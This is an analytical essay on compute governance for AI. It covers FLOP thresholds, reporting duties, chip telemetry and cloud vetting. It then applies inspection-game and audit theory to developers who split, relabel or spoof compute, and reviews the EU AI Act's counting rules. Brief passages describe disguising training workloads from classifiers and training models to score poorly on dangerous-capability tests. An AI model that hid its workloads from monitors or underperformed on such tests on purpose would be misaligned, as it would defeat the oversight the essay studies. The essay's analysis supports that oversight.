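# Designing compute governance that assumes monitored parties will game it

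## What compute rules measure and how the measured can respond

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power used to build and run it. "Compute" means the work that AI chips do, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten, and the figures 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP recur in AI rules.

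Developers train a model by running it over a very large body of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Most of that work has traditionally been pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular model gives so many that inference can eventually use far more than training did. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already took the majority of AI compute.

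Training at the frontier needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, linked by a fast network into a cluster so that they can work on one task. Some companies own their clusters. Many developers rent from a cloud provider instead, and outside China three firms dominate that market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Whoever owns the chips, the sum is the same:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that peak achieved × seconds of use

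Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100s, then a leading chip, running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed. A cloud provider knows from its billing how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can look up their peak speed. It has to assume or measure only the share of that speed the chips achieved.

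### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators use compute in large part because developers budget it before they start, so they can know in advance whether a rule will apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts compute with test results, which exist only after development, and with effects on society, which appear only after release. A regulator can hardly use a measure that is available only after training to decide who must take care during training.

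Compute is also expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Compute has also tracked capability. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, and its practical abilities tend to follow, though sometimes in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, for example, and the skill seemed to appear at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a stronger model.

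Everyone in this literature treats compute as only an indirect measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it an "imperfect proxy for risk", since some large models are harmless and some small specialised ones, in biology for instance, may be dangerous. The usual recommendation is to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Testing models for dangerous abilities would measure what regulators care about more directly, but developers can game tests too, by training a model to score well on safety tests or poorly on tests of dangerous abilities.

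### Four instruments

A compute threshold is a total of training operations above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The developer calculates this total, generally from its own records, and so has the first opportunity to distort it, either by giving a false figure or by choosing what to include to suit itself. The industry has no agreed standard for what to include, which leaves developers room to choose. Many estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's rule also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning an earlier New York rule on AI, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and the result was "widespread null compliance".

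A reporting trigger is an event or quantity that obliges a party to report to an authority, and it can apply long before a model exists. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on possession of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so the government would also have learned who was able to carry out a run that large, even if they had not planned one. The observable facts are purchases, plans and rentals, which the owner, developer or cloud provider reports. Each could mislead the authority by staying silent or by describing one project as several.

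Telemetry consists of routine readings from chips and servers, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Operators already collect much of it to keep their machines working. A workload classifier is a program that infers from such readings whether chips are training a model, running one or doing other work. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to have a distinctive pattern, with tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little traffic outside. A cloud customer cannot rewrite the operator's readings, but it does control the work that produces them. Heim and colleagues thought customers could alter their workloads to escape some checks, though probably with some loss of performance, but rated billing records "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. An operator that reports on its own machines controls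 both the work and the records.

In cloud vetting, a provider checks who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the computing power for. It keeps this information on file and passes information to the authorities where the law requires it. Much of what is on file comes from the customers, who can falsify a good deal of it. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately control a high-risk client. The provider may also distort the results, since it loses revenue whenever a check turns a customer away.

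### Splitting, relabelling, spoofing and honest change

Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below a threshold. Bankers call it "structuring" when a customer breaks one transaction into several smaller ones to avoid triggering the bank's automatic report to the regulator. Relabelling means declaring or presenting a workload as a kind that carries lighter duties. Spoofing means sending a monitor signals that do not reflect what the hardware is doing.

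Any of these can be avoidance or evasion. Avoidance follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, while evasion breaks the rule. Which one it is often depends on how the rule is written. If a law counts every training run separately, a developer that plans two runs to stay under the threshold has avoided the law. If the law requires developers to add related runs together, a developer that reports them separately has evaded it. Regulators can respond to avoidance by rewriting the rule, but they need detection and penalties to deal with evasion.

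A threshold can also become less effective when everyone behaves honestly, because better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms alone were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured both effects by training small models on combinations of each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Improved data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and improved models cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the exact multiples may not hold at the frontier.

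In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable of their time, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes post-training. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, which suggests that these totals are hard to estimate without access to a developer's records. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was gaming the 10²⁶ threshold. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that since June the company has recommended a stricter threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, arguing that 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

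Rising budgets have the opposite effect, pushing more models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ line by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while missing some of the ones that matter most.

Some practices are hard to classify as either gaming or ordinary business. In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a larger "teacher", and Epoch AI observes that compute counts typically include the student's training but not the teacher's. Developers distil models because small models are cheaper to run, but a developer could also do it to stay under a threshold. The reported total would be the same in both cases, so a regulator would need evidence of the developer's motive to tell them apart.

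### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In a hypothetical case, twenty developers train models close to a compute threshold, ten just above it and ten just below, and only the ten above need scrutiny. Before the threshold carries any duties, the reported figures sort the developers correctly. Once it does, six of the ten above it find a way to report less. Sixteen developers now report figures below the threshold, and more than a third of them belong above it. The regulator scrutinizes the four that were honest or had no way to hide.

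The reports in that example are false or contrived, but a proxy can also become less reliable while every report stays accurate, because developers shift their effort towards whatever the rule doesn't count. This problem was at issue when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text (also expressed as "perplexity"). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss was "an excellent research tool" but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan warned that a cap on pre-training alone could drive developers towards more reinforcement learning, which raises capability without changing the loss figure.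 Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, called perplexity "gameable". They wrote that it is surely possible to build extremely capable models that never use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it is. They still thought a perplexity limit would do some good alongside other measures. That seems the right lesson to draw from Goodhart's law in general, because how fast a proxy becomes unreliable depends on how much people gain by moving it and how hard it is to move.

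The stakes of a measurement can change with its use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes voluntarily published figures on how the company divides its compute among uses, with plans for outside evaluators to monitor them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar log of chip-hours by type of work as the basis for verifying a slowdown, and expect that use to bring "significant adversarial pressure".

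### Who the monitored parties are

A cloud customer controls its software, its declarations and the identity it presents, but not the provider's bills or power meters. This makes the customer the easiest party to check, because the authority can use third-party reports, meaning information about it that comes from someone else.

A developer that owns its chips both runs the workload and keeps the records, so an authority may have no independent evidence to check them against. Owners and customers are also hard to separate. Sastry and colleagues found that most major developers were either subsidiaries of the largest cloud companies or tied to them by partnerships. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that a company should not escape scrutiny by classifying its compute use as internal.

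Many proposals have cloud providers do the monitoring, but cloud providers are also monitored parties. They hold the best records on their customers, they profit from those customers, and several of them build competing models. They can also move data centres to countries with laxer rules.

States are harder to constrain than companies, and a check that keeps a cloud customer honest may do very little against a government. A government can direct the companies on its territory, restrict inspectors' access and pay for technical work that no private firm would attempt, and a fine does little to deter it. Heim and colleagues describe a comparable gap in computer security, where a careful provider's standard protections stop most opportunistic attackers but are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed groups.

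### Why the evidence has to come from several fields

Compute rules have almost no track record. The American executive order lasted from October 2023 to January 2025, and the EU adopted its AI Act only in June 2024. The technical tools are just as new. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, lists workload classification, verification of compute use and tamper-resistant hardware among the unsolved problems, and describes many of the tools it surveys as "hypothetical and speculative". Classifiers have scored well in research settings, but mostly on workloads that the researchers ran themselves and nobody tried to disguise.

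Tax authorities, banks and environmental regulators have spent decades measuring people and companies that would rather report a different number. Their records show how people and companies behave when real money is at stake, which no laboratory test of a classifier can do. But only technical analysis and experiments on chips can show how hard it is to disguise a training run. Enforcement files also contain only the cases that somebody caught. Economic theory and close reading of the legal texts can indicate where gaming would be profitable, but not how many companies will try it. Older fields are most comparable to compute governance when a company calculates its own figure, faces more obligations above a fixed threshold and has no outside party reporting on it. They are least useful for understanding how states behave, because states seldom appear in tax or emissions data as the party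 under suspicion.

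## What economic theory says about rules that can be gamed

Economists usually treat rule-breaking as a choice that people make when it pays. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits. A party that cares only about the average outcome will therefore obey a rule when

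chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Only the product on the left matters to such a party, so a regulator could detect half as many offences, double the fine and deter just as well. Because detection is expensive and fines are not, this seems to favour very rare detection with enormous fines, but Becker gave reasons to doubt it. Studies of serious crime in the United States had found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and judges and juries may refuse to convict when a punishment looks excessive. A company also cannot pay a fine larger than everything it owns.

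### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given, but inspectors also respond to what they expect to find. Game theorists study this in the inspection game, in which a party chooses whether to break a rule while an inspector chooses whether to look. Suppose that an undetected violation gains the party g, a detected one costs it F, and compliance brings it nothing either way. Suppose also that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. When the inspector looks with probability p, a violator can expect (1 − p)g − pF, which is zero when

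p = g / (g + F)

An inspection costs the inspector c, and a missed violation costs L. If a share q of parties violate, not looking costs qL on average, so the inspector has no reason to prefer either course when

q = c / L

With g = 20, F = 180, c = 1 and L = 50, the inspection rate is 10 per cent and the violation rate is 2 per cent. Neither side can gain by changing its rate alone. If all parties complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, but if the inspector never inspected, all parties would violate.

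The penalty F appears in the formula for inspections but not in the one for violations, so raising it from 180 to 380 cuts the inspection rate from 10 to 5 per cent and leaves the violation rate at 2 per cent. Christmann (2025) likewise notes that higher sanctions lead an enforcement agency to enforce less often when the agency is itself a player in the game.

This result depends on both sides calculating perfectly. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) instead models a limited population in which citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better. Chance fluctuations eventually wipe out one behaviour. Crime was more likely to die out under high penalties, or penalties barely above the gain from crime, than under penalties in between. When inspectors were very scarce, penalties stopped mattering. If crime also started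 out rare, inspectors found too little to justify their costs and stopped inspecting, and crime took over. AI developers are unlikely to choose their compliance policy by copying a random competitor, so the model is not a reliable forecast of their behaviour. It does suggest that a new regulator should not cut inspections just because the first few find nothing.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the theory to ticket checks in Munich. The gain from a violation there is the fare, so the formula for p becomes the fare divided by the fine. The city's actual figures came close to this. In theory the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences between passengers and times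 of day.

Real inspections also miss violations. If an inspection finds only half of them, the inspector in the numerical example has to inspect 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. If it finds fewer than one in ten, even inspecting everyone all the time is not enough, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can recognise a disguised training run.

### Committing to a rate in advance

The outcome changes if the inspector can commit to an announced inspection rate. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this inspector leadership in *Inspection Games*. In the example, committing to a rate slightly above 10 per cent makes violating worse on average than complying, so the party always complies, even though inspections are about as frequent as before.

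Commitment cuts the inspector's average loss per party from 1 to 0.1. Without it, inspections account for 0.1 of the loss and undetected violations for the other 0.9. With it, only the loss from inspections remains. The party does no worse, because its expected gain from violating was already zero.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended this to an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other party can count. Take two periods, one visit, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation. The best plan is to use the visit in the first period with a probability of one third. If the inspector does use it then, the party can violate safely in the second period, and it will. An inspector with leadership secures compliance for as long as visits remain, but not afterwards. A regulator with a fixed annual number of audits would do well to keep the number it has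 left to itself, or to set a frequency instead of a quota.

Commitment also helps with false alarms. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also accuses more innocent parties, which makes honesty less rewarding. In Avenhaus's model of arms-control treaties, full compliance is stable if the inspector always tests and credibly announces the false-alarm rate beforehand, but not if the inspector decides each time whether to test.

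An inspector who has secured full compliance no longer has any immediate reason to inspect, and outsiders may not notice if the inspections stop. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that it is extremely hard to check whether an authority is following a random audit policy, because almost any sequence of audits could have come from such a policy. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, proposed handing tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. With the right pay scheme, a manager acting in their own interest produces the same result as full commitment. This supports giving compute audits to a body with its own budget and targets, at some distance from ministers who may want to spend the money elsewhere.

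### Which reports to check

Compute rules rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, and a regulator has to decide which reports to verify. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows the return on its project and an investor who can learn it only through a costly audit. Townsend showed that if each report must be either certain to be audited or never audited, the best contract has the firm pay a fixed sum without an audit when it reports a high return. When it reports a return below a certain level, it pays less and is audited. This closely resembles ordinary debt with bankruptcy.

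Audits target reports of low returns because those are the reports a firm has reason to falsify. Developers similarly gain by underreporting training compute, so a regulator should verify claims that a model is below the threshold. If it examines only models declared above the threshold, it will be auditing the companies with the least to hide.

Checking every low report would be wasteful, though. Townsend also showed that random verification can be better for both sides. If every low report is checked, a liar is certain to be caught, but a much smaller chance of being caught is usually enough to make lying unattractive. The authority can therefore audit somewhat less often, save money, and still keep everyone honest. Suppose ninety developers report totals below a threshold, and lying carries the same gain and penalty as in the earlier example. Checking every report would take ninety audits,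 while checking at random would take only about nine. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that random audits of some reports are optimal under very general conditions. They also found that the authority should reward those whom an audit shows to have told the truth. Such a reward makes honesty more attractive relative to lying without raising fines, and it would compensate developers for the disruption of an audit.

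Later work relaxes some of Townsend's assumptions. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers an authority that can audit only some of the parties. The best scheme still uses random audits aimed at particular reports, but the authority must also adjust what it grants each party so that honest reporting stays worthwhile. *Audit Evasion* (2024) drops the assumption that an audit always finds the truth. The audited organisation can work to make audits less effective, and the best response is a policy that cycles over time.

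### Why a bare threshold rewards splitting

No inspection rate deters lawful splitting, because its expected penalty is always zero. Whether it pays depends on the shape of the rule.

Let T(x) be the burden that a rule places on an activity of size x. A party can present an activity of size a + b as a whole, with burden T(a + b), or as two parts, with burden T(a) + T(b). Splitting never pays only if

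T(a + b) ≤ T(a) + T(b) for all a and b

A constant charge per unit meets this condition exactly. So does a constant charge plus a fixed registration fee, since a party that splits its project in two pays the fee twice. A burden that is zero below a threshold and positive above it fails. If duties with a burden of 10 apply above 100 units, a project of 150 units bears that burden, but the same project split into two of 75 bears none. Moving the threshold does not help, because two projects just below it will always add up to more than the threshold.

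Splitting a project usually has a cost, in lost efficiency or extra administration. If that cost is s, a developer gains from splitting when T(a + b) − T(a) − T(b) is greater than s. In the example, a developer that would lose 12 by splitting keeps its project whole. If the duties rise from 10 to 15, it splits. Stricter duties above a threshold therefore give developers more reason to split projects to stay below it, so a regulator that tightens the duties also has to guard against splitting.

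A burden proportional to compute would remove the incentive to split, but it would also fall on the universities and small firms that thresholds are meant to spare. The other remedy is to apply the threshold to the sum of all related parts. Splitting then becomes evasion, so penalties and audits apply again. The rule has to define "related", for example by common ownership or by contribution to the same model, and someone has to be able to check which parts meet that definition.

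Auction theorists call a mechanism false-name-proof if no participant can gain by taking part under several identities, even when nobody can detect that they are doing so. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) introduced the problem with online auctions in mind. It examines a well-known type of auction in which each winner pays for the loss its presence causes to the others, and in which honest bidding is the best strategy for anyone with only one identity. Suppose two items are for sale. One bidder offers 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, and a second values each item at 6. Under one name, the second bidder wins both items and pays 10. Under two names bidding 6 each, it still wins both but pays 4 per name, or 8 in total.

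A 2003 paper by Yokoo had already described a pricing condition that prevents this: a bundle must never cost more than several identities would pay in total for its parts. This is the splitting condition with prices in place of legal burdens. But Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of this type can always give the items to those who value them most while ensuring that no bidder takes a loss. A regulator that cannot tell who is behind a cloud account faces a similar choice between burdening small users and tolerating some splitting. Customer identity checks are valuable largely because they give the regulator a way to avoid that choice.

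### Measures that respond to incentives

A developer can also keep its project whole and change what the regulator sees. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) concerns workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Rewarding a measured task draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get higher scores but less teaching of what the tests leave out. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage. Kaplan describes the same effect in warning that a cap on pre-training could push developers towards reinforcement learning. The regulator can respond by measuring more activities or by attaching smaller consequences to the existing measure.

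Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, also accounted for some parties being better at gaming than others. Parties differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in how easily they can shift it. Suppose one developer would naturally report 120 units and cannot change that figure, while another would report 140 but can lower it by 50. When little depends on the reports, the developers report 120 and 140, and the regulator can see which project is larger. When a lot depends on them, the developers report 120 and 90. As the stakes rise, the reports contain more information about who is good at gaming and less about the size of each project.

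Frankel and Kartik also found that showing the same data to more observers can make it less informative for those who already had it, because each new observer gives people another reason to adjust it. They later concluded that a decision-maker facing manipulable data should commit to reacting to it less strongly than would seem right after the fact. Regulators might apply this by making duties increase gradually with the reported figure, so that a small change in the figure never brings a large reward.

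*Test Design Under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) is about outright falsification. An authority wants to approve only applicants who meet a standard, but applicants can secretly alter what the test measures, and larger alterations cost more. The best test sets a stricter standard than the one the authority wants met. Applicants who barely meet the real standard falsify their results to reach the stricter one. Those who fall short of the real standard would have to falsify more, and the test discourages them by sometimes approving them even if they falsify nothing.

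A legislature is unlikely to adopt this, because the law would expect deserving companies to cheat a little and would let some undeserving ones through by lottery. Compute rules could still use the model's safety margin, which sets the operating limit stricter than the level that causes concern. In the model, the test's usefulness also depends heavily on the cost of falsifying. If falsifying costs nothing, every company produces the same result and the test is useless, however cleverly the authority designs it.

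### A simulation of firms that learn

These models mostly describe the behaviour firms settle into, not how they learn it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates the learning itself. It examines whether "computable" rules, meaning rules precise enough for software to apply, make it easier for firms to find the limit of what is legal. A compute threshold is an extreme case of such a rule, at least once everyone agrees on how to count compute.

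Each simulated market had 80 firms and ran for 240 periods, and each version of the rules was simulated 30 times with different random seeds. In every period, each firm chose one of seven strategies, from doing much more than the rule required to breaking it openly. Firms learned by trial and error which strategies were profitable and copied successful competitors. The simulation recorded how many firms were just inside the legal limit, both by their true conduct and by the noisy signal the regulator saw, because a more precise signal can make firms look more tightly clustered even when their behaviour has not changed.

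The five versions differed in how clear the rule was and how the regulator responded. Two had rules that never changed, one vague and one clear. In a third, the regulator adjusted the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rose. In a fourth, the regulator learned by trial and error, as the firms did. The fifth, anti-gaming version combined adjustments with random variation in audits and an "outcome guardrail", under which the regulator intervened when there were signs of actual harm. It used the same expected number of audits as the regulator's budget allowed without these features.

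| Rules, as simulated by He | Firms just inside the limit, by conduct | Firms just inside the limit, by signal | Consumer harm | Formal violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Clear, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Clear, adjusted | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Clear, learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Clear, anti-gaming | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

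Making the fixed rule clearer moved more firms to the edge and raised harm. Adjusting the rule reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on clustering, because firms moved to the new edge. The learning regulator did better, but it changed the rules far more often than any other approach. The anti-gaming design reduced both harm and clustering, although 80 per cent of firms still used some edge strategy, compared with 87 per cent under the clear fixed rule.

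Most of the improvement came from the guardrail. Removing it raised harm in the anti-gaming version from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation in audits raised it only to 0.179. With a third more audits but neither feature, harm was 0.196. This is awkward for AI policy because a guardrail works only if someone can observe harm early, and the worst harms people fear from AI may give no such warning.

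Harm was slightly lower under the vague fixed rule than under any other. This is weak evidence for vagueness, because the simulation has no courts, lobbying or differences in legal advice, which is where vague rules cause much of their trouble. The simulation also assumes several of the effects it finds. In the model, a clearer rule brings a more precise signal, but it also makes firms adjust faster, copy each other more and do more harm through loopholes. The share of firms at the edge was 0.376 with the more precise signal alone, against 0.413 with all these effects together.

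Even with high penalties, open violation also accounted for nearly half of the simulated firms' behaviour under the clear fixed rule. The costs and harms in He's simulation are design choices, not estimates from any industry, and the small statistical error reflects repeated runs of one model. The simulation shows that learning firms can cluster at a threshold, much like the bunching that tax researchers find in real returns, but it doesn't show how much clustering to expect from AI companies.

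### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Even if clear rules help firms find the edge of what is allowed, keeping the legal duty itself secret would be self-defeating, because a developer cannot plan for a threshold it doesn't know. He argues that firms should be chosen at random for closer scrutiny, but that chance should never create "hidden substantive law".

Inspection rates also work better when they are public. Deterrence depends on what a party expects, so if an authority inspects 10 per cent of the time but everyone believes the rate is 1 per cent, it pays for the inspections and gets violations anyway. The authority does have to hide where the next inspection will fall. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for computer networks, where a defender can monitor only some connections at a time. Choosing them at random helps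 if the attacker knows the odds but not the current choice. If the attacker can see the choice, random monitoring does no better than the best fixed arrangement. Munich's ticket inspectors had this problem because they could be recognised.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the detection method, such as the signs a workload classifier uses to distinguish training from other work. Publication lets outside experts find mistakes and lets an accused company contest a result, but it also lets a determined violator learn what to disguise. Secrecy delays this, though perhaps not for long, because a company that sees which of its activities attract questions will gradually work out the method. Secrecy also leaves honest companies unable to avoid false alarms. A method that stops working once it is described is a weak basis for a legal duty. A reasonable compromise is to publish the duty,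 the audit rate and the tested error rates, and to let independent reviewers examine the confidential details.

Some uncertainty will remain whatever the regulator publishes. Slemrod (1988) treated the unpredictability of a tax auditor's judgement as a policy tool, alongside audit frequency and penalties, because the tax authority can reduce it by clarifying the rules. If developers cannot predict how an auditor will count their compute, a cautious one may stay well below the threshold or simply report, while a bold one may choose the reading that favours it most. Vague rules therefore probably burden careful developers more than the companies that most need watching.

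### Where AI developers fit the theory badly

Much of this theory concerns large populations, such as taxpayers or train passengers, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. This makes oversight easier in one respect, because a regulator could afford to inspect every company, and the main reason to use random audits would be to save money. Small numbers also suit game theory, which Christmann considers most promising when each actor's choice matters to the others.

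A regulator's commitment to audit is harder to verify when there are few developers. If it promises to audit each of five developers with a 10 per cent chance every year, there is a 59 per cent chance that it audits nobody in a given year, so outsiders could take a long time to notice that it had stopped auditing. A few large companies can also get to know their inspectors well and press for gentler treatment. Rivalry between the companies may help somewhat. In *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing*, two agents compete for a prize and a controller then asks the loser whether the winner cheated. The controller tests only after an accusation, and both cheating and testing become less frequent. In this model, only losers who also cheated make accusations, so a regulator should not treat an honest rival's silence as evidence that the winner complied.

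Nobody knows the size of the harms either. The loss L from a missed violation might be 50 or 5,000, which changes the violation rate an inspector tolerates, c/L, by a factor of a hundred. This matters less to an inspector who can commit to an inspection rate in advance, because the rate needed to deter violations, g/(g + F), does not depend on L. But it does depend on the developer's gain, g, which is just as uncertain. If being first with a powerful model is worth 2,000 instead of 20 and the penalty F stays at 180, the necessary rate rises from 10 to 92 per cent. Inspections that miss one violation in ten could then not deter the developer, even if they were certain to take place. For a catastrophic harm, any penalty comes too late, so the regulator would have to detect the violation while training is still under way.

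Fines hardly matter when a state backs the violator, and a government may value the result far more than any company would. Avenhaus's treaty model covers states, but the sanction in it is whatever the state loses through exposure. If a government gains 20 from a successful violation and loses 180 if exposed, inspectors can miss up to 90 per cent of violations and still deter it. If the two figures are reversed, they can miss no more than 10 per cent.

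## How the written thresholds and reporting duties treat splitting and relabelling

Splitting is evasion only if a compute law adds related activities together, so much depends on what the law treats as a single model or a single developer. The existing texts differ considerably on this.

### What the EU counts as one model

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. If a model presents "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

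The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to calculate that total. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Once a model's large pre-training run starts, the Commission treats everything the provider does to it as work on the same model, even after release. A provider therefore cannot turn one model into two by dividing its training into stages.

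A developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges existing models adds up the compute that went into each. Operations at low numerical precision count as much as any others.

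The Commission does not count safety tests and other diagnostic work, or exploratory research that helped only through what people learned from it. Nor does it count the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave room for relabelling, because counted and excluded work may involve much the same arithmetic on the same chips. For example, discarded samples count if they were part of a successful effort to generate data, but not if they came from a failed experiment, and an inspector would need the developer's own records to tell the difference.

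The exclusion for distillation may matter most. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count towards its student's total, even though the student may gain much of the teacher's ability. The company has separate duties for the teacher if it sells it. Those duties may apply even if the company only uses the teacher internally, because the Commission regards a model as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product. But a company could dispute whether a teacher is essential in this way, and the guidelines don't cover that case.

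The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. Towards this threshold, providers count only compute that directly updated the model. Relabelling a general model as a specialised one should not exempt it, because the Commission looks at what the model can do. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model may be covered below 10²³.

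### When another company modifies the model

Splitting a project between companies is harder to address, because many businesses adapt other companies' models for ordinary reasons. As a rough test, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.

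A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as its cutoff. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. If the original model passed the relevant threshold, this cutoff is never more lenient than one based on the real figure, so the modifier gains nothing by not asking for it.

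The one-third rule applies only to organisations acting independently of the provider. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and the Commission may look at who controls the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider. The Commission decides such cases individually, so its decisions will depend heavily on whether it can see the contracts between the companies.

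### Notifying the Commission

Providers must estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining how they reached it. If they expect to stay below, they don't have to notify the Commission, but they must keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life.

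This fits poorly with Townsend's analysis of audits, which suggests checking the reports that companies have most reason to falsify. Here a company claims to be below the threshold by saying nothing, which leaves no report to check. The Commission has other ways to find companies that wrongly stay silent. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record training compute in their documentation and supply it on request, although most open-source models below 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt. Companies that build on a model can also file complaints about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission.

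Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ when the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers must document their assumptions, so an inspector could check whether a company's errors are all in the same direction. Requiring notification for estimates of about 7.7 × 10²⁴ or more would be simpler, since a 30 per cent error could not take any lower estimate over the threshold.

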